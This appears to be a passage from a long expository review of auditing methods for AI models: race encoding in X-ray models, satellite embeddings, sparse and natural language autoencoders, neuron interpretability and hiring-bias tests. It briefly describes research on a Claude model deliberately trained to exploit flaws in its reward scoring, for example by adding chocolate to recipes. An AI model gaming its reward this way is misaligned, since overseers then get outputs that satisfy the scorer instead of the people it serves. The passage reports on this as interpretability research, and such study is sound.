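The ImageNet model had not been trained on X-rays, yet race could be predicted from its activations about as well as from the disease model's. So a score of 0.78 is no evidence that the disease model learned about race during its training. But a model can still use information that would have been in its activations without that training, just as Model B uses *r* regardless of where *r* came from.

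Glocker and colleagues checked the errors for signs that the models used race. With one threshold for all patients, the models wrongly labelled ill Black patients "no finding" at a rate 3 to 5 percentage points above the 20% target. But the groups also differed in age and in how many patients were ill. In one collection, Black patients were five to eight years younger on average. When the researchers resampled the test data to match the groups on age and disease, the gap almost disappeared. A gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which the models flagged less often in Black patients, whether or not they had it.

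Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. It predicted disease about as accurately as the model trained only on disease, which suggests that race adds little useful information. Race was much easier to predict from the joint network, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher. This makes it less likely that accuracy stayed the same because the disease-only model already had all the racial information it could use. Race and disease also varied mostly along different directions in the joint network's activations. The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but they warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

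### Comparing thousands of models

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained and compared 3,456 chest X-ray disease models that differed in task, training method and settings. They measured how well a probe could read age, race or sex from each frozen model, and how much the model's error rates differed between groups. For "No Finding", they counted an error when a model called an ill patient healthy. If a model does this to 30% of ill patients in one age group and 10% in another, the fairness gap is 20 percentage points.

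Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No Finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Sex | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, though they acknowledge that a model can encode an attribute without using it. The correlations fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because a training setting could increase both the encoding and the gap without one causing the other. Age is especially hard to interpret because older patients are ill more often, so a model that detects disease will almost inevitably encode something about age.

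Measuring how much a model encodes about an attribute is useful even if the cause is uncertain. Yang and colleagues tested ways of choosing a model for a new hospital when only data from the original one is available. Choosing the model that encoded the least about the attribute worked better on average than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. Fairness there often didn't carry over. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer on the original data were less fair on the new data.

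However, making a model fairer in this sense can have drawbacks. For "No Finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies. Some attributes should also inform a diagnosis, as sex does for breast cancer.

### Why these findings are compatible

Sutariya and Petersen, who review much of this evidence, conclude that diagnostic models learned racial shortcuts only to a minor degree, if at all, because the models encode race about as much as an ImageNet model does. This is consistent with the results of Yang and colleagues, who compare disease models with one another. The models that encode slightly more about race than others have larger gaps, even if a typical disease model encodes no more than a generic network does.

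The strongest correlations also mostly involve age, and Glocker and colleagues found that age, unlike race, was visibly aligned with disease in the activations. Their results on race partly agree with those of Yang and colleagues. Effusion is the task where Glocker and colleagues found a gap for Black patients that resampling didn't remove, and Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between racial encoding and the gap for effusion too.

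There is very good evidence that scans contain information about race and that disease models retain some of it. The evidence that the models use this information to diagnose disease is weaker and depends on the disease. None of these studies changes the racial information inside a trained disease model to see whether the diagnosis changes, which would be a more direct test.

AUCs from different studies are also not closely comparable. In Sutariya and Petersen's own disease model, the race probe reached an AUC of only 0.64, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 in *Reading Race*. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal images, kept one per patient and distinguished four racial and ethnic groups instead of three. Cropping the images to the lungs reduced the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on data from another hospital and hardly affected diagnosis, but made no difference on data from the original hospital.

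### Turning a place into a vector

AlphaEarth Foundations, a model from Google, compresses a year of satellite images into 64 numbers, called an embedding, for every 10-metre square of land. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) explains how it works. The model treats the images of a location like a video, combining information across dates and neighbouring squares. During training, it had to reconstruct many kinds of data from the embedding, including radar images, surface temperatures, climate data and elevation. Google computed the published embeddings from optical and radar images alone.

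Because the model also processes the surroundings, the vector for a house partly reflects its street. Another model, Tessera, computes 128 numbers from a year of images of a single square, without using the neighbouring squares. *Applying foundation model embeddings towards urban livability evaluation* (2026) describes two other models, one that produces 1,536 numbers for each 10-metre square and one that produces 384 numbers at a resolution of 160 metres.

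Once trained, a location encoder needs only a latitude and a longitude, not an image. It expands these coordinates into a longer list of numbers with functions such as sines and cosines, then passes the list through a small neural network (Betti, Ricke and colleagues, 2026, *What's in an Earth Embedding?*). In a simple version of the expansion, a longitude θ becomes (cos θ, sin θ), so 180° east and 180° west, which are the same meridian, both become (−1, 0). Adding cos 2θ, sin 2θ and further terms lets the network distinguish places that are closer together.

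Two of these encoders, SatCLIP and GeoCLIP, are trained much like CLIP, but with coordinates in place of captions. Training moves the embedding of a location towards the embedding of an image from that location, a satellite image for SatCLIP and an ordinary photograph for GeoCLIP. After training, the encoder can retrieve what it has learned about a place from the coordinates alone, much as a language model can retrieve facts about a person from a name.

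### What place embeddings predict

Gong, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space*, tested whether embeddings of satellite images can predict 14 facts about neighbourhoods in six American metropolitan areas. They averaged or otherwise combined the vectors within each neighbourhood, trained standard prediction models on 80% of the neighbourhoods and tested them on the rest. These are some of the R² values for AlphaEarth and for Prithvi, another model:

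| Measure | AlphaEarth | Prithvi |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commuters who drive alone | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Share who use public transport | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Obesity | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Physical inactivity | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Violent crime rate (logarithm) | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Median household income (logarithm) | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Petty crime rate (logarithm) | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Share who cycle | 0.16 | 0.10 |

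Obesity isn't visible from above, so predicting it from satellite images presumably works because it varies with things that are visible, such as the density of housing.

The random split also makes the task easier. It can put one neighbourhood in the training set and the one next to it in the test set, so a model can do well partly by recognising the area. Recognising the city helps too, since far more people take public transport in New York than in Houston. When Gong and colleagues analysed each city separately, AlphaEarth's average R² for travel was about 0.15 in Houston, compared with 0.48 for all cities together.

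AlphaEarth's R² for income was 0.44 for all six cities together but 0.63 in Atlanta, 0.66 in Seattle and 0.60 in Los Angeles. One plausible reason is that rich neighbourhoods look different from city to city. A large plot with a garden may be a strong sign of wealth in one city but only a weak one in another, so a model that learns the link in one place may predict income poorly elsewhere.

Some researchers add data that reflects people more directly. *Earth AI* (2025) describes a Google system that combines AlphaEarth with Population Dynamics embeddings to predict health statistics and disaster risk for small areas of the United States. According to *Planetary Prediction Engine* (2026), the Population Dynamics embeddings capture patterns in income, demographics, movement and health, so they raise more obvious audit questions than images of roofs and fields do. *AEF-Econ* (2026) finds that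 AlphaEarth performs worse on social and economic tasks and argues that it needs to be adapted further for them.

### Looking inside place embeddings

A good prediction doesn't reveal what an embedding contains. To find out, two groups split embeddings into features with sparse autoencoders.

Betti and colleagues applied them to three location encoders. In Climplicit, which specialises in climate, one feature was active for rainforest in the Amazon basin and another for deserts in Australia. Other features combined unrelated things from one region, such as fields and deserts around the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. The features accounted for more than 90% of the variation in Climplicit's and SatCLIP's embeddings, but only about half to two-thirds of the variation in GeoCLIP's.

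They also described each embedding as a combination of words from a fixed list. GeoCLIP's words were quite specific for Paris, which people photograph a lot. For Siberia, they included "tundra" but also general terms unrelated to geography. The average cosine similarity between an embedding and its description was between 0.30 and 0.46. Squaring these values shows that the descriptions captured only about 9% to 21% of an embedding.

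Betti and colleagues mapped which parts of an image best matched its location. For GeoCLIP these were landmarks, street signs and sometimes a distinctive lamp post. For SatCLIP they were mostly roads, the edges of rivers and ports, and large structures such as bridges and stadiums.

Benson and colleagues used a stricter comparison to examine AlphaEarth and Tessera. They first checked how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each of AlphaEarth's 64 numbers could help detect. The median was 12, so a typical number has no simple meaning. Of the features from one sparse autoencoder, 88% matched at most one group, but most of these matched none (80% of all features), and only 8% matched exactly one.

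They then repeated the test with an autoencoder whose feature directions were random and never trained, and 89% of its features matched at most one group. The reason is simple arithmetic. A feature counted as a match if its AUC for a concept was at least 0.65. Suppose a feature is active on a share *p* of water pixels and on nothing else. An active water pixel always scores above a pixel without water, and an inactive one ties, so

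AUC = *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = 0.5 + *p*/2.

Reaching 0.65 requires *p* to be at least 0.3. But only 16 of the 1,024 features are active on a typical pixel, so the average feature is active on 1.6% of pixels. Most features will therefore match nothing, regardless of what they have learned.

The trained features described AlphaEarth's embeddings much more accurately than the random ones, leaving 2.7% of the variation unexplained, compared with 22%. But the count of matching concepts doesn't show that people can understand the features. The original numbers in the embeddings were better at detecting a given concept, with an average AUC of 0.84 for the best ones, compared with 0.75 for the best features.

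Some features that seem to represent climate may simply be detecting regions. One was active mainly on trees and shrubs in tropical rainforest climates, and another on those in subarctic and continental climates. But when Benson and colleagues divided forests into random compact areas of the same size, the areas matched the climate maps about as well as the features did.

### When roads stand in for poverty

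Governments and aid agencies that have no recent survey can use satellite data to estimate where poor people live. Betti and colleagues warn that such estimates may depend on infrastructure, which is easier to see from above than poverty itself. They cite work by Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock on urban-rural disparities in satellite-based poverty maps.

In a hypothetical country, 60 of 100 villages are poor, as are 20 of 100 city neighbourhoods. The villages have dirt roads and the city has paved ones. A model that marks every place with dirt roads as poor classifies 60 villages and 80 neighbourhoods correctly, so its accuracy is 70%. But it misses all 20 poor neighbourhoods, wrongly marks 40 villages as poor, and can't distinguish poor villages from the others. An agency that used the model to decide which places get aid would send nothing to the urban poor.

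A high overall score can hide this problem, just as a model can get a high R² for world coordinates by placing cities in the right country. Auditors should measure accuracy separately in cities and villages, and among places with similar roads and buildings. If a model can't separate richer from poorer places within these groups, its predictions probably reflect infrastructure.

Auditors can also test how a model responds to changes over time. If the government paves the road to a poor village, a model that relies on roads to estimate wealth will rate the village as richer the next year, even if nobody there earns more. AlphaEarth's embeddings are annual, so an auditor could compare wealth estimates from before and after the paving with surveys of household income.

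## Reading activations without fixing the question in advance

A probe can detect only the attributes an auditor has thought to label. An auditor who trains probes for gender, race and class won't learn whether a chatbot also takes a user for a non-native speaker of English, and nobody can list in advance every guess a chatbot might make about a user. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders need neither a list nor labelled examples, because they learn by compressing activations and rebuilding them. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features, which researchers name afterwards, while a natural language autoencoder describes the activation in English. The auditor then has to check whether the names and descriptions are accurate.

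### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, most of them zero. The decoder holds one direction *d* for each feature and adds the active ones up:

*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector. In a common version, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

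The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Other versions instead cap the number of active features, like the one for satellite embeddings that allowed 16 out of 1,024.

Suppose an activation for Paris is (3, 4), *b* is zero, and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two directions, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. Using the third direction alone gives a lower penalty because the total strength is 5 rather than 7, so Paris gets its own feature even though the space has only two dimensions. Real autoencoders also have many more directions than dimensions. They are built this way because, according to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the concepts overlap.

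The training loss doesn't refer to meaning, so a person or another model has to read the texts that most activate a feature and label what they have in common. The usual test of a label is whether it predicts where the feature will be active in new text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this test can't distinguish a label for what the feature does from a label for something that merely occurs alongside it. The apparent climate features in the satellite embeddings may have had this problem.

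Researchers also need to check that their method doesn't produce findings when there is nothing to find. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. The paper collects similar cases in AI, where probes and sparse autoencoders gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

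### The Golden Gate Bridge and the London boroughs

The best-known feature comes from a 2024 study in which Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and also for pictures of the bridge. According to a summary posted in the discussion of *i am the golden gate bridge* on the forum LessWrong, the nearest features were for other places in San Francisco and California. When Anthropic amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. AI Engineer, a conference series for developers, describes the feature as a learned pattern across many neurons that is normally active for the bridge or for San Francisco. An auditor who sees the feature active therefore can't be certain that the text is about the bridge.

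The same study showed how incomplete a set of features can be. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder, which had 34 million features.

The loss function suggests why. In the example above, a separate direction for Paris reduces the total strength from 7 to 5 every time Paris comes up. A direction for a village that the training text mentions once would give that reduction only once, so using the direction for something common would lower the loss more. Most private individuals are similarly rare in the training text. An auditor who finds no feature for a local dentist has therefore learned very little about whether the model has information on them.

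Rare ideas can go missing in the same way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit known flaws in the scoring system used to train it. For example, the model put chocolate into recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's odd behaviours.

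### Back to single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to have several unrelated jobs. In late 2026 some of them argued that this was a misreading. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published that October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats each neuron as having two "poles", one for each sign of its activation. He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

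The new figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, much like the Trump neuron in CLIP. Cammarata treats the weaker responses as offshoots of the neuron's main function. But for an auditor checking whether a text refers to Trump himself, these responses are false positives.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tests the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the neurons they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions written by AI agents, a judge could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado that in rare cases activates for tornadoes instead.

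Anthropic's researchers looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its one clear function is to supply the name, so its activity doesn't identify any particular John. Entity cells would be more useful for identifying a particular person, though the evidence for them is strong in only one model. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

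That last result affects how far an auditor can get by reading neurons one at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rises about twentyfold. An auditor may well be able to read each neuron, but the full list is far too long to read.

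Neurons still have a practical advantage, because the auditor doesn't have to train a second network that has its own gaps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so an auditor who already knows the question and has labels would probably still do better with a probe.

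### Describing an activation in English

A feature or a neuron needs a label before anyone can read it. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce text directly. Each consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and has to rebuild the activation. If *z* is the description that the verbaliser writes for *h*, and *R*(*z*) is the vector that the reconstructor returns, the two train together to minimise the average of

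‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to a smaller error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is R² applied to whole activations. Suppose half of all activations are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). Always guessing the mean, (0.5, 0.5), gives a squared error of 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) for the first kind and (0.3, 0.7) for the second, the squared error is 0.18 and the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

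Like the loss of a sparse autoencoder, this loss doesn't require readable or true text. In early experiments, some runs produced gibberish that still let the reconstructor rebuild the activation. Anthropic therefore first trains both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. That alone gives a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser's writing close to this starting style. To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, which made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

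Simple copying can produce a score in the 0.6 to 0.8 range. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it scored 0.64. A verbaliser could therefore score fairly well by quoting the text, without revealing what else the activations encode.

### An English question and a Russian answer

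Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser over five such conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions kept referring to the language of the eventual answer long before the model began writing in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was a non-native English speaker whose first language was, for example, Russian.

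In the Russian case, the model did not need the user's mention of vodka as a cue. "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the vodka did, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that somebody had translated training prompts into English and left the answers in the original language, and they then found training data of this kind.

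This is the best argument for a method without fixed questions. A probe for native language would probably have detected the problem, but nobody had a reason to train one. A model trained to answer questions about activations could have helped only someone who already suspected the answer. The question would also have been a hint to the model, since a model asked whether the user seems Russian can plausibly answer yes without using the activation.

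The faulty data would train a model to infer which language a prompt had been translated from, so the activations may have encoded "this text was originally Russian" rather than "this person is Russian". Either leads to the same odd answer, but only the second describes the user and might also affect other responses, such as advice about visas.

### What the descriptions get wrong

The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, the description of a half-finished rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt. To see which statements are reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbaliser on ordinary texts and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim about the text, though Haiku made some mistakes too.

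The descriptions were right about broad themes more often than about details. For a text about Korean historical records, they correctly named the Joseon dynasty but also referred to a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were near misses of this kind.

Repetition is some evidence that a claim is true. The researchers ran the verbaliser on the last ten tokens of each text, and claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions from earlier positions. But the ten descriptions aren't independent. The same verbaliser produced them all from activations that share nearly all their context, so it can easily repeat a mistake.

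The reconstructor is a weaker check. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

All these results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. They don't show how often claims about the model's own processing are false. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), acknowledges that such claims are harder to verify. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it can also draw conclusions that go beyond what the activation encodes.

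Each description takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical for an auditor to cover a conversation of more than about ten thousand tokens. Each verbaliser also covers only one layer.

More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report that it rose in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. They trace part of the problem to the requirement that the reconstructor return a single best guess. For example, one description might fit activations of −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 or 2 otherwise. The best guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so they earn the same reward even though they describe different things.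 Their alternative, Flow-NLA, scores a description by the whole range of activations that fit it. This slowed the growth in false claims and kept the gains in useful information.

Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded true claims directly. Doing this for a short final phase made checkable claims considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbaliser placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy mentioned only a "likely university setting". The judge neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, so this training does not directly encourage accuracy in the claims that are hardest to check.

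### Native languages, secret words and capitals

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal facts about a writer that the text doesn't state. They used 849 English essays by native speakers of nine languages, including Thai, Urdu and Arabic, along with blog posts by writers of different ages and extracts from books of different periods. They removed texts that gave the answer away. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language, age or period, either from the text or from descriptions of its own activations while it processed the text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of the 32 wordings of the question.

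A small model's activations can support a better guess at a writer's native language than the model gives when asked. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen, so an auditor who only wants to know what an essay reveals about its author should show it to a stronger model. The descriptions are useful for learning what Qwen encodes.

After the first 100 of 500 training steps, performance stopped improving on the blog writers' ages and declined on the books' periods, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a fact can drop out of the description if it contributes little to rebuilding the activation. The model may therefore have encoded a user's age even if the description doesn't mention it.

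*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the verbaliser merely rewrites the nearby text, using models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Plain copying can't explain this, but a verbaliser could still guess the word from the hints.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence, because its verbaliser described vectors that no text had produced. The researchers made these vectors by adding and subtracting the activations of paired words, such as capitals and their countries or cities and their states. The activation for "Greece" minus the one for "Athens" plus the one for "Oslo", for example, should give something like "Norway". Across all kinds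 of word pairs, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the expected word, and the subtracted word hardly ever appeared. In cases where the activation of the added word (here "Oslo") never led to the expected word on its own, the combined vector still did so 77% to 82% of the time. The verbaliser's descriptions clearly depend on what is in the vector, at least for well-known words and places.

### Looking for Colombia in Qwen

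The Russian case inspired a small study of users from one country. In *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 prompts in Colombian Spanish and translated each into English. A third contained an explicit sign of Colombia, a third a single subtle cue, and a third no national cue. The researchers took a description at the end of each quarter of the prompt, and Claude Sonnet recorded whether it mentioned a nationality. They also counted mentions of Colombia separately:

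| Prompts and what the description mentions | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit sign: any nationality | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Subtle cue: any nationality | 10% | 20% | 50% | 78% |
| No cue: any nationality | 10% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Subtle cue: Colombia | 0% | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| No cue: Colombia | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the end of the prompt, 7 of 9 descriptions mentioned a nationality when there was a subtle cue, compared with 2 of 10 when there was none. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2.3% of the time. However, the researchers made four such comparisons, and the simplest correction for this lowers the significance threshold to 1.25%, which the result does not meet.

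More importantly, the result counts mentions of any nationality, not just Colombian. Elsewhere in the data, the verbaliser had named Spain, Turkey or Canada instead of Colombia. Only one of the nine final descriptions for subtle cues named Colombia or something unmistakably Colombian, compared with none of the ten without a cue, and chance could easily produce that difference. Potes Velasco and colleagues call their evidence directional and the study exploratory. Their data support the claim that a subtle cue may make the descriptions more likely to mention some nationality, which is weaker than their conclusion that the model comes to represent Colombian identity from a single cue.

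When a description names the wrong country, we also can't tell from the description where the error arose. Qwen's activations may encode only "Spanish-speaking", with the verbaliser adding Spain, or Qwen itself may represent the user as being from Spain. The second error would matter to a Colombian asking about tax or voting.

### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness is built into the training objective. A description can identify an activation by mentioning whatever sets it apart from others. It can also characterise the activation by stating what role it plays, but the reconstructor needs only the identification.

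Suppose a description reads, "The user mentions night shifts on a ward, and the model doubts that she could become a doctor." The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the score would be the same whether the second half was true, false or missing. If the second half does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score by moving the vector closer to the original, and a false claim with similar wording would raise it just as much. This fits the finding that deleting a near miss harmed the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated falsehood.

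One reply is that editing a description can change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description of Claude's activations partway through the rhyme, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the original activation. About half the time, the rhyme changed to match. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but point out that the evidence comes from the model's changed behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. They propose routinely editing the doubtful clause and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause. If it does, the auditor can steer with the difference and check whether the model behaves as the clause predicts.

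Their objection is sound, but it also applies to other methods. A probe labelled "wealth" may detect expensive cars, and the label on a sparse feature can be wrong in the same way. Few people would mistake a probe's numerical output for an account of the model's reasons, though, whereas a fluent sentence about doubting a nurse's abilities already reads like a finding.

### When the subject is a real person

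These descriptions most often get the details wrong. An invented king in a description of Korean history does no harm, but details are usually what matters when the description is about a living person. For example, a description might correctly say that a text concerns someone's health but falsely add that the user has HIV, and that person could lose a job or a relationship once the claim appears in an audit file. A plausible error is worse than an absurd one because it fits everything else the reader knows.

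Reading more descriptions makes a reader more likely to find both true inferences and invented ones. If a true inference appears at 20% of positions, someone who reads ten positions has an 89% chance of finding it, assuming the positions are independent. But if the verbaliser invents a criminal record in 2% of descriptions, someone who reads fifty has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. A reader who isn't looking for anything in particular will notice the criminal record and may pass over the other 49 descriptions. The same kind of uncorrected search produced the dead salmon's apparent brain activity.

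A private person's details are also harder to check. Any reader can look up Angela Merkel's birthplace and see that a description has it wrong, but there may be nothing to check a description of the dentist with two or three web pages against. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study, so it probably shares that model's tendency to fill gaps with plausible guesses. Given an activation for a dentist called Michael Jordan, it might add facts about basketball from its own weights.

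Finally, a false detail in a description may come from either the chatbot or the verbaliser. Suppose a description of a conversation about a lost driving licence refers to "a user convicted of drink-driving", and the user can show that there was no conviction. The chatbot may have inferred one, in which case it may be treating an innocent person as an offender, or the verbaliser may have made it up, in which case the auditor would be wrong to blame the chatbot. Until an independent test shows which happened, the auditor should record only the theme, that the model may be inferring something about the user's legal history, and leave the conviction out of the file.

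## Testing whether an encoded attribute changes the output

To find out whether a chatbot treats a user as an offender, or assumes that a nurse is a woman, an auditor has to change the input or the model and see whether the answer changes. Even a perfect probe can't replace this step, because a diagnostic model can encode a patient's race without using it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) points out that probes can beat chance on meaningless noise, which a model is unlikely to use.

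An auditor can change either the input or the activations. Changing the activations can show which representation is responsible for an effect, but it's easier to get wrong.

### Swapping the cue in the input

The simplest test compares how often the model says yes to the same résumé under different names:

effect = *P*(yes | woman's name) − *P*(yes | man's name)

Economists have long tested human employers in this way. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) applied a version of the method to 29 models and 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status. The candidates also differed in qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of a stated attribute from the effect of, for example, another year of experience.

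Models with post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than White ones and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Base models, which lack this training, showed the same pattern much more weakly. In ten matched pairs of models, post-training made the advantage for women about five times as large.

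Swapping a label shows whether it changes the choice, but not how. Wang and colleagues also measured how far changing the label moved the last token's activation towards choosing one candidate over the other. In Olmo-3-32B, post-training shifted this measure in favour of women and Black candidates in the deeper layers, and slightly against disabled candidates. The measure shows which layers the effect appears in, but it doesn't identify the representation of gender or race that produces it.

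### Editing the activations

In a simplified example, a model's activations have only two numbers. The average activation is (6, 8) for résumés with women's names and (3, 4) for those with men's names. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a gender direction of length 1, *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The position of an activation *h* along this direction is *h* · *u*, which is 10 for the women's average and 5 for the men's. The midpoint is *b* = 7.5.

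One résumé produces the activation (10, 5) with a woman's name and (7, 1) with a man's. If the model recommends an interview whenever the second number is above 2, only the woman gets one. The auditor can edit these activations in three ways:

| Edit | Formula | Woman's version | Man's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *h* | (10, 5): interview | (7, 1): no interview |
| Steering, α = −5 | *h* + α*u* | (7, 1): no interview | (4, −3): no interview |
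| Removal (ablation) | *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u* | (4, −3): no interview | (4, −3): no interview |
| Affine editing | *h* − (*h* · *u* − *b*)*u* | (8.5, 3): interview | (8.5, 3): interview |

Steering moves the woman's version to where the man's version was, and she no longer gets the interview. TalkTuner, the dashboard for chatbot users, steers this way when a user changes a trait. A successful edit shows that the model can respond to the direction, but not that it normally does. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), steering along a direction for expertise changed hiring rates in every model. Without steering, however, only the Gemma models' decisions were sensitive to the candidates' expertise, while the Llama models relied on other attributes.

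Removing the direction is a stronger test of whether the model uses it. If the gap between the two versions disappears, the gap must have depended on something along that direction. But removal can also disrupt the model, because it moves activations to 0 along the direction when the groups normally lie around 5 and 10. In the example, this makes the model reject both candidates.

Affine editing moves activations to the midpoint instead. This removes the same difference between the two versions with a much smaller change, so any effect is less likely to come from damage caused by the edit. The model treats the man and the woman equally after either edit, but it rejects both after one and selects both for interviews after the other.

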